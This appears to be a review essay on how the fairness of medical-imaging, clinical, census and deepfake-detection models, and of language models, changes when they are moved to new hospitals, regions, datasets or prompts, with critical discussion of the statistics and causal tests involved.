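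If the test did use 1,000 resamples per rule, its P values imply that a random resample for the low-encoding rule had a smaller excess gap than one for the smallest-gap rule about 76% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. That figure is for encoding measured by how accurately the regression predicts the group. When encoding is measured by the AUROC of the same predictions, the figure is only about 59%. For DANN against ordinary training, it is about 80%. The advantage is therefore modest compared with the uncertainty about it. Because all the rules faced the same 42 settings, comparing them setting by setting could have been more informative.

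Trafton, of MIT's news office, reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that networks trained with adversarial methods were "slightly" fairer on new patients than those trained with methods such as GroupDRO. Yang and colleagues show the difference in percentage points only in a chart.

The result also doesn't establish that low encoding causes fairness at other hospitals. The networks with the least encoding probably came mostly from the two adversarial methods, which change more about a network than its encoding. Some networks may also encode less about everything, including disease, and the limit on AUROC excludes only the worst of them. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change the encoding of one attribute without changing the rest of the network's behaviour. The cause matters less to a developer who only wants to choose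 among finished networks, and the rule has the advantage of requiring no data from the new hospital.

### Models trained on images and text

The networks in these experiments learned from images with disease labels. Newer medical models learn from images paired with text, such as radiologists' reports, and can then look for a disease that a user names. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five collections of chest X-rays. One might expect CheXzero to inherit fewer of the labellers' biases because it doesn't use disease labels.

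On 666 images from CheXpert, the model had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings and did as well as three radiologists or better. But rates of missed disease differed more between groups for the model than for the radiologists. About 5% of CheXpert images are from Black patients, so a random sample of 666 would include about 36 such images, and fewer with any one finding. The comparison by race is therefore imprecise, despite very small P values, which are again based on 1,000 resamples.

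In MIMIC, the model wrongly cleared women, Black patients and patients aged 18–40 more often than others. The disparities persisted in CheXpert, NIH and VinDr. This is compatible with the inconsistent correlations among the Boston networks, because one model can disadvantage the same group at every hospital even when the fairness ranking of many models changes between hospitals. Groups that were wrongly cleared more often also had fewer false alarms, which resembles the threshold effect that Lotfinia and colleagues describe.

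The model was tested on 48 findings in PadChest, the Spanish collection. The rates at which it missed a finding differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 of the findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80 for 45. For breathing tubes in the neck, the age gap was 100 points, so the model found every tube in one age group and none in the other. However, only 163 images showed such a tube, and about 14 of those would come from the younger group if the age groups have their usual shares.

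A simple classifier could also predict patients' demographics from CheXzero's representations more accurately than radiologists could from the images. On 480 images balanced across groups, the classifier identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18–40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and little better than chance on race.

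Training a model further on a hospital's own data may widen such gaps. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, a 2025 comparison of X-ray models trained on image–text pairs, found that further training increased unfairness by age and sex in every model except GLoRIA. Small gaps also don't guarantee a good model. In *FairLLaVA*, a 2026 study of models that write X-ray reports, several general and medical models had small gaps between groups but wrote much worse reports than the leading models.

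General-purpose chatbots allow a stricter comparison, because a researcher can describe the same patient as belonging to different groups. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports a test of three 2025 models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 286 cases, each in eight versions that differed only in the patient's race and sex. With simple prompts, the researchers found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups. When they asked the models to reason step by step, they found none, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of prompt. Because the cases were otherwise identical, differences in scanners or disease severity cannot explain these gaps. The step-by-step prompts may only have made the gaps too small to detect.

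### Averages that hide failing patients

Accuracy carried over from Boston to the other hospitals on average, but an average can improve while results get worse for most patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases among 1,800 chest X-ray networks. The networks were trained on CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and VinDr to detect whether an X-ray showed a finding, and the external test used 71,433 images from MIMIC.

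Across all the MIMIC images, the correlation between a network's accuracy at the training hospitals and its accuracy in Boston was 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm, OODSelect, to search for the subset of a given size with the lowest correlation. The algorithm gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to lower the correlation, with a penalty that keeps the subset near the chosen size. It found a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Networks that were more accurate at the training hospitals tended to be less accurate on these images.

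A hypothetical pair of networks shows how both correlations can be true.

| Accuracy in Boston | Subset (77% of patients) | Other patients (23%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, more accurate at the training hospitals | 70% | 95% | 75.8% |
| Network 2 | 72% | 75% | 72.7% |

Network 1 is 3 points more accurate on average because it does far better on 23% of patients, but network 2 is better for the other 77%.

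A search this flexible might find a strange subset in any data, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. They used some of the networks to choose the images and others to measure the correlation. The correlation stayed negative, though weaker, when the two sets of networks had entirely different architectures. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Among the images that networks misclassified most often, the correlation was near zero, so the subset did not simply consist of hard or mislabelled cases. But none of the checks used new patients, so they don't show that the pattern would hold for the next 55,000 patients in Boston.

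The size of such subsets depends on the data. A subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up 40% of the tissue-slide images from one hospital, but 6% of a collection of drawings and photographs of everyday objects. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior researcher, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The correlations don't establish this, because −0.3 is a weak tendency and even −0.60 doesn't mean that the best network overall came last on the subset. They also don't show how much accuracy patients lose.

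Although the subsets are not demographic groups, a smaller subset of 5,000 chest X-rays differed significantly from the full collection in its mix of patients by sex and race, and in the shares with medical devices and with less common conditions of the lung's lining. The hidden failures are therefore connected to fairness only indirectly. The model that looks best at a hospital could perform equally well for women and men and still be a poor choice for a large set of patients of both sexes. Finding those patients with OODSelect would take labelled images and hundreds of networks, which is feasible for a research group but hardly for a hospital with one purchased model.

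### Testing where the model will be used

In Trafton's article, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers of the Boston study, advises hospitals to evaluate any outside model on their own data and to train their own models if they have enough data. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation and relied on the developer's own assessment. By May of that year, the agency had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology. Yang and colleagues called for regulators to consider monitoring models in real use, including for any loss of fairness.

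The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the data behind high-risk systems to take account of the geographical and functional setting where people will use them. It also requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them. It does not require a separate fairness test at each hospital.

A local test needs fewer patients to detect a large gap than a small one. Suppose a model wrongly clears 20% of sick men and 23.2% of sick women, a gap as large as the one that appeared in Boston. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a hospital would need about 2,600 sick patients of each sex. For a gap of 12 percentage points, about 200 in each group would be enough. Many hospitals could gather data on 2,600 sick patients of each sex over time, but few could do so for a racial group that makes up 3% of their patients.

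## How can one find out which change in the data broke fairness?

A fairness gap at a new hospital may come from a change in the patients, the diseases or the equipment, and each calls for a different repair. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs differ between the hospitals and reweight the data, with little success. The second hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right repair is to calibrate the measurements. The investigators could not have learned this from the input data alone.

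Schrouff and colleagues developed a procedure for narrowing down which change broke fairness. They draw a graph of which variables affect which, then test where in the graph the two settings differ.

### A graph with a node for the setting

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For the skin-condition network, the graph has arrows from a patient's group $G$ (age and sex) to the condition $Y$ and the photographs $X$, and from $Y$ to $X$. Another node, $E$, represents the setting (training or deployment). An arrow from $E$ to a variable means that the variable's distribution differs between the settings even among cases where its other direct causes have the same values.

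This definition separates direct changes from inherited ones. If the patients at a new clinic are older, conditions of old age will be more common there and appear in more of the photographs. But if each condition is as common within each age group as before, and looks the same, the only arrow from $E$ goes to the group.

| Arrow | Kind of change | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|
| $E \to G$ | Demographic shift | Age and sex in the two settings |
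| $E \to Y$ | Prevalence or annotation shift | Conditions, among people of the same age and sex |
| $E \to X$ | Covariate shift | Photographs, among people of the same age and sex with the same condition |

### The test, step by step

To test for an arrow from $E$ to a variable $U$ with direct causes $V$, Schrouff and colleagues do the following:

1. Split the data from each setting into two parts.
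2. On one part, train a classifier to predict from $V$ which setting a case comes from.
3. Give each case in the other part the weight $w = 1/P(E=e \mid V)$, where $e$ is the setting it really comes from. Cases that are unusual for their setting count for more, so the causes have the same distribution in both settings.
4. Compare the weighted means of $U$ with a t-test.
5. Repeat on random resamples of the data, and test whether the resulting t-statistics average zero.

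For example, suppose a condition affects 10% of young and 30% of older patients everywhere. The training clinic has 750 young and 250 older patients, and the new clinic has the reverse. The condition affects 15% of patients at the training clinic and 25% at the new one. A young patient has a 75% chance of coming from the training clinic, so the weight is 1.33 for young patients there and 4 for young patients at the new clinic. After weighting, young and older patients count equally at both clinics, and the rate is 20% at each. The difference in rates came entirely from age, so the graph needs no arrow from $E$ to $Y$. If the condition affected 40% of older patients at the new clinic, the weighted rates would be 20% and 25%, which would indicate an arrow from $E$ to $Y$.

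The mean of a set of photographs isn't useful, so the researchers replace each photograph with the scores of a network they trained to recognise the conditions. If the scores for the same condition in similar patients have different distributions in the two settings, the photographs must too.

To check how often the tests gave false alarms, researchers compared random samples of the US skin cases with each other. The false alarm rate was 2–8.5%, close to the intended 5%. They then removed some younger patients with acne from one sample, which raised the average age of its acne cases by about ten years. The tests correctly detected changes in age and skin conditions, and none in the photographs.

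### Skin conditions in the United States and Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues trained ten copies of the skin-condition network, from different random starts, on 12,024 adult cases that patients had submitted to a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. The inputs for each case were one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. The possible outputs were 26 common conditions and "other", and a prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the network's top three. They tested the copies on 1,924 further US cases and 1,843 from Colombia.

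| Age | US accuracy | Colombian accuracy | Change (points) | Colombian patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | −6.7 | 314 |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | −8.2 | 340 |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | −14.2 | 419 |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | −18.9 | 226 |

Accuracy fell in every age band, but almost three times as much for the oldest patients as for the youngest, so the largest gap between bands widened from 1.05 points in the US to 12.86 in Colombia. Because some bands had so few patients, the margin of error is about 5 points for the US gap and about 7 for the Colombian one. The gap therefore grew, but the network may have been slightly less fair in the US than it appeared. The other 544 Colombian patients were children. The network's training data included no children, yet its accuracy on them was 85.3%, higher than on any adult band in Colombia.

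The US and Colombian data differed in all three ways. The median age was 40 in the US and 44 in Colombia, while the proportions of women and men were similar. Among people of the same age and sex, three of the 27 condition categories differed significantly in frequency. For example, among women aged 65 or over, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data, and actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin, was more common in the Colombian data. The photographs also differed for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition, including in number. Older women with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, had a median of three photographs in the US and five in Colombia.

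The tests show that these things changed, but not which change caused the gap. The age mix is the least likely cause, because a change in the size of an age band does not by itself change the accuracy within it. A different mix of conditions within a band can change its accuracy, since some conditions are harder to recognise than others, but this does not explain the whole gap. Even among cases of seborrheic keratosis, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the US, although there were few cases.

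The arrows also don't show which gaps will open. After the same shift, the gap between women and men was about 1 point and the gap between skin types was about 6 points, though the skin-type comparison included only 53 US and 131 Colombian patients with the darkest skin.

### From general to cardiac intensive care

The second case used records from one Boston hospital. The network predicted whether a patient would stay more than three days, using 59,351 features from the first 24 hours, including medications, laboratory results and vital signs. It was trained on patients in general intensive-care units and tested on 10,442 patients in two cardiac units.

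| Group | Accuracy in general units | Accuracy in cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Women | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Men | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| Age 18–29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Age 30–44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| Age 45–64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| Age 65–89 | 76.6% | 77.2% |

The network became slightly more accurate overall, but mostly for men, and Schrouff and colleagues report that the gap between the sexes grew from about 1 to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but patients aged 45–64 went from average accuracy to 3.5 points above it, leaving those over 65 as the only group below average.

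The graph for this task also included earlier illnesses and treatments. Patients in the cardiac units were older, and 65% were men, compared with 50% in the general units. Among patients of the same age and sex, five of 30 types of earlier illness differed in frequency. Treatments differed too, even after weighting for age, sex and earlier illness. The tests found no direct change in laboratory results and vital signs (P = 0.45) or in length of stay (P = 0.18).

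Doctors send patients to a unit because of what is wrong with them, so an arrow from $E$ to earlier illnesses doesn't mean that a cardiac unit causes vascular disease. The data did not include the reason for admission, which the researchers believe drives most of the other variables. This one unrecorded difference could therefore account for several of the arrows.

### What the diagnosis implies for the remedy

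Several remedies are possible when there is only a single arrow. A model that satisfies equalized odds will still satisfy it if only the group mix has changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proved that the same is true if only prevalence has changed. After a prevalence shift, a developer can also correct the scores by reweighting with unlabelled cases from the new place. Reweighting can also work when the inputs cause the outcome, as risk factors do, and only the mix of inputs has changed. It is less suitable when a new camera makes the same condition look different, because the training data may contain no similar images to give more weight to.

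When arrows point to every variable, as in the skin case, Schrouff and colleagues found no existing method that guarantees fairness. One approach with guarantees uses only inputs that meet the conditions for a gap to carry over, but after a compound shift there may be no such inputs. Fine-tuning, or training the network further on cases from the new place, may help somewhat. But it needs labelled cases, produces a separate network for each place, and offers no guarantee in these circumstances.

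Two experiments support this assessment. In the first, the researchers adjusted the intensive-care network's decisions so that error rates were equal across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, so a hospital that tested only those units would have considered the problem solved. In the cardiac units, however, the accuracy gap rose from 7 to 11.4 points and the equalized odds gap rose from 5 to 16.

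The other experiment, joint training, added cases from skin-cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand to the US training data and tested the network again in Colombia. The age gap was 4.3 points on the combined training sources and 11.4 in Colombia. The accompanying chart, which counts only the network's top answer, shows that the gap in Colombia had been 11.5 points before, so pooling seems to have made almost no difference. Pooling also made the training data less like the Colombian data in some respects. Five conditions now differed in frequency instead of three, because the added clinics saw far more skin cancer.

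Here, the diagnosis mainly helped rule out remedies. A remedy without a guarantee might still work, but the tests don't show how well.

### Where the tests can mislead

The results depend on the graph that the researchers assume. Suppose a disease becomes more common but looks the same in images as before. If the arrow runs from disease to image, the tests should find one change, in how common the disease is. If it runs from image to disease, they would find two, in the mix of images and in the risk of disease for a given image. A developer with the wrong graph would mistake a prevalence shift, which is relatively easy to correct, for a compound shift.

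Comparing means can miss a change that matters for fairness. In the example of the two clinics, suppose the condition affected 20% of both young and older patients at the new clinic, instead of 10% and 30%. The weighted rate would still be 20%, so the test would detect no change. Yet for a network with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both age groups, the demographic parity gap would fall from 14 percentage points to zero.

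Something similar seems to have happened in one of the validation checks. Schrouff and colleagues shuffled the condition labels in one sample, which broke the link between label and photograph. Cases labelled as acne now showed all kinds of conditions, so the photographs under each label had changed. The researchers found significant changes in the frequency of 19 of the 27 categories, but no change in the photographs under each label. They counted the second result as a success because they had not altered the photographs, but the test had missed a real change.

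A test may also find no change because it has too little power to detect one. In intensive care, a classifier could tell from age, sex, earlier illness and treatment whether a patient was in a general or a cardiac unit with 87% accuracy. Few patients in one kind of unit therefore resemble those in the other, and a handful with very large weights can dominate the comparison. The researchers limited weights to 10 in some tests, which makes the result more stable but leaves the causes imperfectly matched. They acknowledge that the test for length of stay was probably underpowered, so its P value of 0.18 is poor evidence that nothing changed. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) makes a similar point about tests for discrimination in university admissions. Under its assumptions, a significant result shows unfairness, while a non-significant one is inconclusive.

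In large samples, by contrast, even trivial differences become significant. The Australian and New Zealand data had 21,661 cases, and 25 of the 27 categories differed significantly in frequency from the US data, compared with three for Colombia. The larger sample and the different kind of clinic both contribute to this result, and the number of significant tests doesn't separate their effects. The last step of the procedure may add to the problem because, as described, it treats the resamples as independent evidence. The P values for the Boston chest X-ray networks seem to have the same weakness.

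Finally, the tests apply only to people who appear in the data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that independence tests and comparisons between groups can both be invalid when the data are a biased sample. Suppose a registry contains only patients referred for a biopsy, and doctors refer sick patients less often in one group. A network could be well calibrated for both groups in the registry but underestimate risk for that group outside it. Detecting this would require outside knowledge of how doctors make referrals.

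### How much did each change contribute?

Knowing which of three changes caused most of the gap is more useful to a hospital than knowing only that all three happened. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing a change in data among its causes with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a model's performance.

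The same calculation works for a fairness gap. Suppose the gap is 2 points at the old hospital and 18 at the new one. It would be 6 points if only the disease mix had changed, and 8 if only the scanner had. The scanner adds 6 points if it changes first and 12 if it changes second, and its Shapley value is the average:

$$\phi_{\text{scanner}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(8-2) + (18-6)\big] = 9 \qquad \phi_{\text{disease}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(6-2) + (18-8)\big] = 7$$

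The two values add up to the full 16-point increase. No one observes a hospital where only the scanner has changed, so researchers estimate the intermediate figures by reweighting the training cases. This fails if the new scanner's images resemble nothing in the training data.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) divides a network's loss in performance between changes in the images and changes in the annotations. The network outlines brain lesions in multiple sclerosis and is scored on how well its outlines overlap with an expert's. When the expert changed, the method attributed an average loss of 7.4 points to the annotations and 1.6 to the images. When the hospital changed, it attributed 6.5 points to the images and 2.6 to the annotations. The larger share went to the right cause each time,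 but the standard deviations were 6 to 9 points and the data came from only 53 patients. The study also measured average performance rather than a gap between groups.

*ShapShift* (2026) attributes changes in a model's average prediction to changes in the makeup of the population. A demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' average predictions, so a developer could run the method once for each group and subtract the results.

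A simpler division needs no causal graph. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in a subgroup's error rate into two parts. Let $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$ be the error rates among people with inputs $x$ in training and in deployment, and let $\mathbb{E}_0$ and $\mathbb{E}_1$ be averages over the people in each setting. For a subgroup $g$, the change is

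$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_0 \mid g] - \mathbb{E}_0[Z_0 \mid g]}_{\text{different inputs}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_1 - Z_0 \mid g]}_{\text{different outcomes for the same inputs}}$$

If a group's error rate rises only because more of its images are blurred, the first part accounts for the whole rise. Calculating both parts for two demographic groups and subtracting one group's values from the other's would split the change in their error-rate gap into the same two parts.

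The SHIFT method searches for any sufficiently large subgroup whose error rate has risen by more than a chosen amount. It looks for the subgroup in one part of the data, checks it in another, and then tests which variables could explain the rise. For example, a neural network trained on Nebraskan census data to predict who has public health insurance lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup of about half the population for which the loss was 19.4 points, and demographic variables could explain it. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables raised the AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining on everything raised it to 0.730, although the margins of error overlap.

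In the other case, a tree-based model for hospital readmission lost 6.1 points of accuracy at a second hospital. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both parts of the change. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. As with the fictional sepsis model, the solution was to correct the measurement. After the correction, the part due to different inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

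In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected a harmful change in outcomes only 56% of the time. It also flags any variable that can't be ruled out as an explanation, so it flags more variables when the data set is small. Its second stage works on images only if someone has first described them in terms of named features.

Tools that rank the inputs a model relies on cannot replace these methods. *FMMO* (2026) reports an experiment that altered the distribution of age and race in a model's data. Overall accuracy barely changed, but false-positive rates rose by 33% for the protected group and 26% for the other group. A standard explanation tool did not list age among the five most important features before or after the change.

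A gap can also differ between places even when its causes are similar. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) compared deaths in intensive care between African-American and White patients in the US, and between Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients in Australia. It separated the effects of background factors such as age, the effects of illness and admission, and any remaining direct effect. According to the review *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), the overall disparities pointed in opposite directions, but the underlying mechanisms were consistent. A model's fairness gap could reverse in the same way, although the study concerns deaths rather than model errors.

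When the settings being compared are periods of time, one comparison may not be enough to identify the cause. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examined models that estimate property values. If cheap and expensive homes rise in price at different rates while the model and its estimates stay the same, the errors shift from one segment to the other. The effect of introducing a new model therefore depends on both the market and the model's quality, and a study of one introduction cannot separate the two.

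## Does the same failure occur outside medical imaging?

Most evidence so far comes from medical images. Fairness gaps have also changed when researchers moved models between US states, between hospitals' intensive-care records and between collections of face videos, although many of these models were simpler than neural networks. For language models, distribution shift is hard to define, so most studies test whether bias measured with one set of prompts also appears with another.

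### Income prediction in US states

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) built prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. In the main task, a model uses ten facts about a person, including age, race and sex, to predict whether they earn more than $50,000. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of small decision trees, so the results don't directly show how neural networks behave.

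The researchers trained a model on data from one state and tested it on the 49 others. Its accuracy and its demographic parity gap between racial groups could each rise or fall in ways that were hard to predict. Even when the researchers gave each group its own threshold so that the model satisfied demographic parity in the training state, the gap could reappear in other states.

Time had much less effect. A model trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate on data from 2018, but its demographic parity gap stayed almost constant, whether or not the researchers had adjusted it for fairness.

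One explanation is that incomes changed over those years while each group's inputs stayed much the same, which is the condition for this gap to carry over. If wages rise while the $50,000 threshold stays fixed, more people with the same job, education and hours will earn above it. The model then makes more mistakes, but its predictions for people with the same inputs don't change. The inputs do differ between states.

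*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) measured which variables had changed in the same survey, and the results fit this explanation. Between states, the divergence score was 0.255 for race, about 0.03 for sex, working hours and type of employer, and 0.0001 for income. Within states from 2014 to 2018, it was 0.1 for income and below 0.01 for every input. A change in racial mix would not by itself change a gap between racial groups, but changes in working hours and type of employer could.

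However, Chen and colleagues, who mainly prove a bound on how far a gap can grow, also show that demographic parity can deteriorate over the same four years. They trained linear classifiers with separate thresholds for women and men. A classifier trained on one state's 2014 data could have a larger gap and lower accuracy on that state's 2018 data, although the gap changed by at most a few percentage points in their examples from California and Texas. This doesn't contradict the stable national result, which concerns race. A national gap can also stay constant while the gaps within some states grow and those within others shrink.

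Neural networks seem to follow the same pattern. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023) tested them on shifts from Michigan to California and from 2016 to 2018, and reports that both made fairness worse. In the income task, results varied more after the change of state than after the change of year, with every training method tested. The paper takes this as a sign that networks easily settle on different solutions when the shift is geographic.

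Fairness methods can also miss their targets when a model is used in a state it wasn't trained on. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) describes income models trained on 80,000 Californians and tested in 11 other states, where White residents made up 68–95% of the population. One standard method constrained the fairness gap during training, and another corrected the finished model's decisions. With both methods, the gap exceeded its target in all 11 states.

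Pooling data from all the states did little harm in the experiments by Ding and colleagues. A single national model was 81.7% accurate, with a gap of 17.7 percentage points between White and Black people. Separate models for each state were 82.8% accurate, with a gap of 16.9 points. More data didn't close the gap in true-positive rates. That gap was 11.5 points in a 1994 data set of about 50,000 people and 14.8 points in the 2018 data, which covered 1.6 million. The two tasks are not equivalent, because $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994. But part of the error in predicting income is noise, which more data can't remove.

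### Deaths in intensive care

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, studied 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals in eICU, the US intensive-care database. They used logistic regression, not a neural network, to predict death in hospital from 14 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. They trained models at one hospital and tested them at another, using the ten hospitals with the most stays, and then did the same across four US regions.

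They measured fairness by comparing the share of deaths a model missed among a combined group of African American, Hispanic and Asian patients with the share it missed among all other patients. They set the threshold at the test hospital's death rate, which assumes the hospital knows this rate in advance.

| Median (middle half of results) | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 (0.778–0.832) | 0.804 (0.795–0.813) |
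| Calibration slope (ideally 1) | 0.853 (0.725–0.983) | 0.968 (0.904–1.018) |
| Gap in missed deaths, in points | 9.3 (4.6–16.8) | 4.0 (1.8–7.4) |

Singh and colleagues found that a model for predicting patient deaths missed more deaths among minority patients in some pairs of hospitals and fewer in others. These differences did not track changes in AUROC or calibration, so a hospital that checked only those measures could overlook a racial gap. Pooling hospitals by region made AUROC and calibration more consistent, but racial gaps remained.

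Chance may explain much of this. After a move from the Midwest to the West, the gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4. That interval implies a standard error of about 6.4 points, which would produce a median gap of about 4.3 points between two groups with identical true rates. The reported median for regions was 4.0. The hospital samples were a third as large, so chance alone would produce a median gap of roughly 7.5 points, compared with the 9.3 reported. Some of the variation between hospitals may therefore be real, but probably less than appears in the table. Noise would also obscure any relationship between the gap and AUROC.

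One hospital had only 74 minority patients. At the death rates typical of these hospitals, about three to seven of them would have died, so a single death could change the group's result by 14 points or more.

The study's design, with real hospitals and racial groups, closely matches the failure in question, but its model does not. Schrouff and colleagues used a neural network, which is a closer match, and the gap between the sexes widened when they moved it from general to cardiac intensive care.

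### Detecting manipulated faces

Deepfake detectors classify images of faces as real or manipulated. In *FairReL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine of them, all deep neural networks trained on the FaceForensics++ (FF++) collection. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the fakes in the FF++ validation images and kept that threshold for every other collection.

The most useful external test is DFDC, a collection from a public deepfake-detection challenge, because it has the same six groups as FF++ (Asian, Black and White women and men). The study's two other collections have no images labelled Asian, and one of them has only 30 images of Black women. For seven of the detectors, the table shows the largest percentage-point difference between any two groups in either the false-positive or the true-positive rate.

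| Detector | Designed for | AUROC, FF++ | AUROC, DFDC | Largest gap, FF++ | Largest gap, DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Ordinary training | 0.885 | 0.606 | 12.1 | 37.2 |
| CLIP | Ordinary training | 0.924 | 0.624 | 11.4 | 39.5 |
| Effort | Accuracy on new data | 0.948 | 0.651 | 10.4 | 40.3 |
| GenD | Accuracy on new data | 0.954 | 0.669 | 10.0 | 41.4 |
| PG-FDD | Fairness | 0.928 | 0.637 | 8.8 | 34.0 |
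| FairAdapter | Fairness | 0.933 | 0.622 | 8.4 | 33.2 |
| FairReL | Fairness | 0.961 | 0.663 | 7.4 | 30.0 |

Every detector had a larger gap on DFDC than the least fair detector had on FF++. Detectors designed for fairness kept an advantage over the others. Among the five not designed for fairness, the order almost reversed. GenD, for example, had the smallest gap on FF++ and the largest on DFDC. Fairness on the training collection would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing among these five, as it was for the chest X-ray networks from Boston.

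The detectors ranked images about equally well in every group. AUROC differed between the best- and worst-served groups by 0.8 to 2.6 points on FF++ and by 1.1 to 2.2 points on DFDC. However, the effect of the threshold changed. Lu and colleagues' figures for two detectors on DFDC imply that Effort flagged about 44% of real faces as fake and FairReL about 37%.

Flagging so many real faces can by itself widen the gap between groups. Suppose the scores of real faces follow a bell curve in two groups, and one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. A threshold that flags 10% of the lower-scoring group flags 16% of the other. If all scores then rise until the threshold flags 44% of the lower-scoring group, it flags 56% of the other. The gap grows from 6 points to 12, although the groups' scores are no further apart. This effect could explain part of the increase on DFDC, but the gaps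 there grew at least threefold.

The rest could come from several differences between the datasets. Black people appear in 3% of FF++ images and 30% of DFDC images, and the datasets also differ in recording conditions and manipulation methods. The study doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

This experiment is closer to the medical imaging failure than the census and intensive-care studies are, because it tests deep networks with fixed thresholds on new data and measures errors by demographic group. But accuracy collapsed along with fairness. Every detector had an AUROC below 0.67 on DFDC, so none would be much use there even if its errors were equal across groups. The 63,225 images are also video frames, and frames from the same video resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 63,225.

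### Why shift is hard to define for language models

This failure is harder to test for in language models than in X-ray networks. A researcher can compare the patients in an X-ray network's training data with those at another hospital. A language model learns from a large part of the web, so a prompt with new wording may still resemble thousands of training passages, and it is unclear whether that prompt lies outside the training distribution. Few of these passages have group labels, and the relevant group could be that of the author, the person described or the user.

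For a language model, most fairness measures also have no value from training to compare with the value in use. The model first learned to predict the next word, not to classify people as sick or healthy, or as hired or rejected, so its training data has no base rate or false-negative rate for those decisions. Later training on instructions and on people's preferences between answers adds further distributions.

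Researchers can still compare one set of prompts with another. The weighted average from the two X-ray machines applies here too, with the type of prompt as the hidden condition. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, argues that a fairness gap can't be compared or reproduced unless researchers disclose the distribution of prompts used to measure it. As an example, it cites a finding that writing "one person" instead of "a person" changes the demographic mix in pictures from two image generators.

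Standard tests may be a poor guide to real use. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) criticises many of them for using simple, fixed prompts that feel unnatural. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, found that widely used test sets have imbalances that can distort the results.

### Does bias carry over between prompts?

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested this with 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and contain a male or female pronoun. The model has to decide which occupation the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, bias is the difference between how often the model chooses that occupation for a male pronoun and for a female one. They measured bias first from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation of the sentence, and then by asking the model a multiple-choice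 question.

They also tried prompts intended to reduce bias. One asks the question with neutral placeholders first and then with the original terms. Another reverses the stereotypes, for example by stating that all flutists are men. The table gives the average size of the bias, in percentage points, and how strongly the bias correlates with the original bias across occupations.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
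|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias, continuations | 36.9 | 22.0 | 29.5 |
| Average bias, question | 27.8 | 9.9 | 28.2 |
| Correlation, question | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Correlation, neutral placeholders | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
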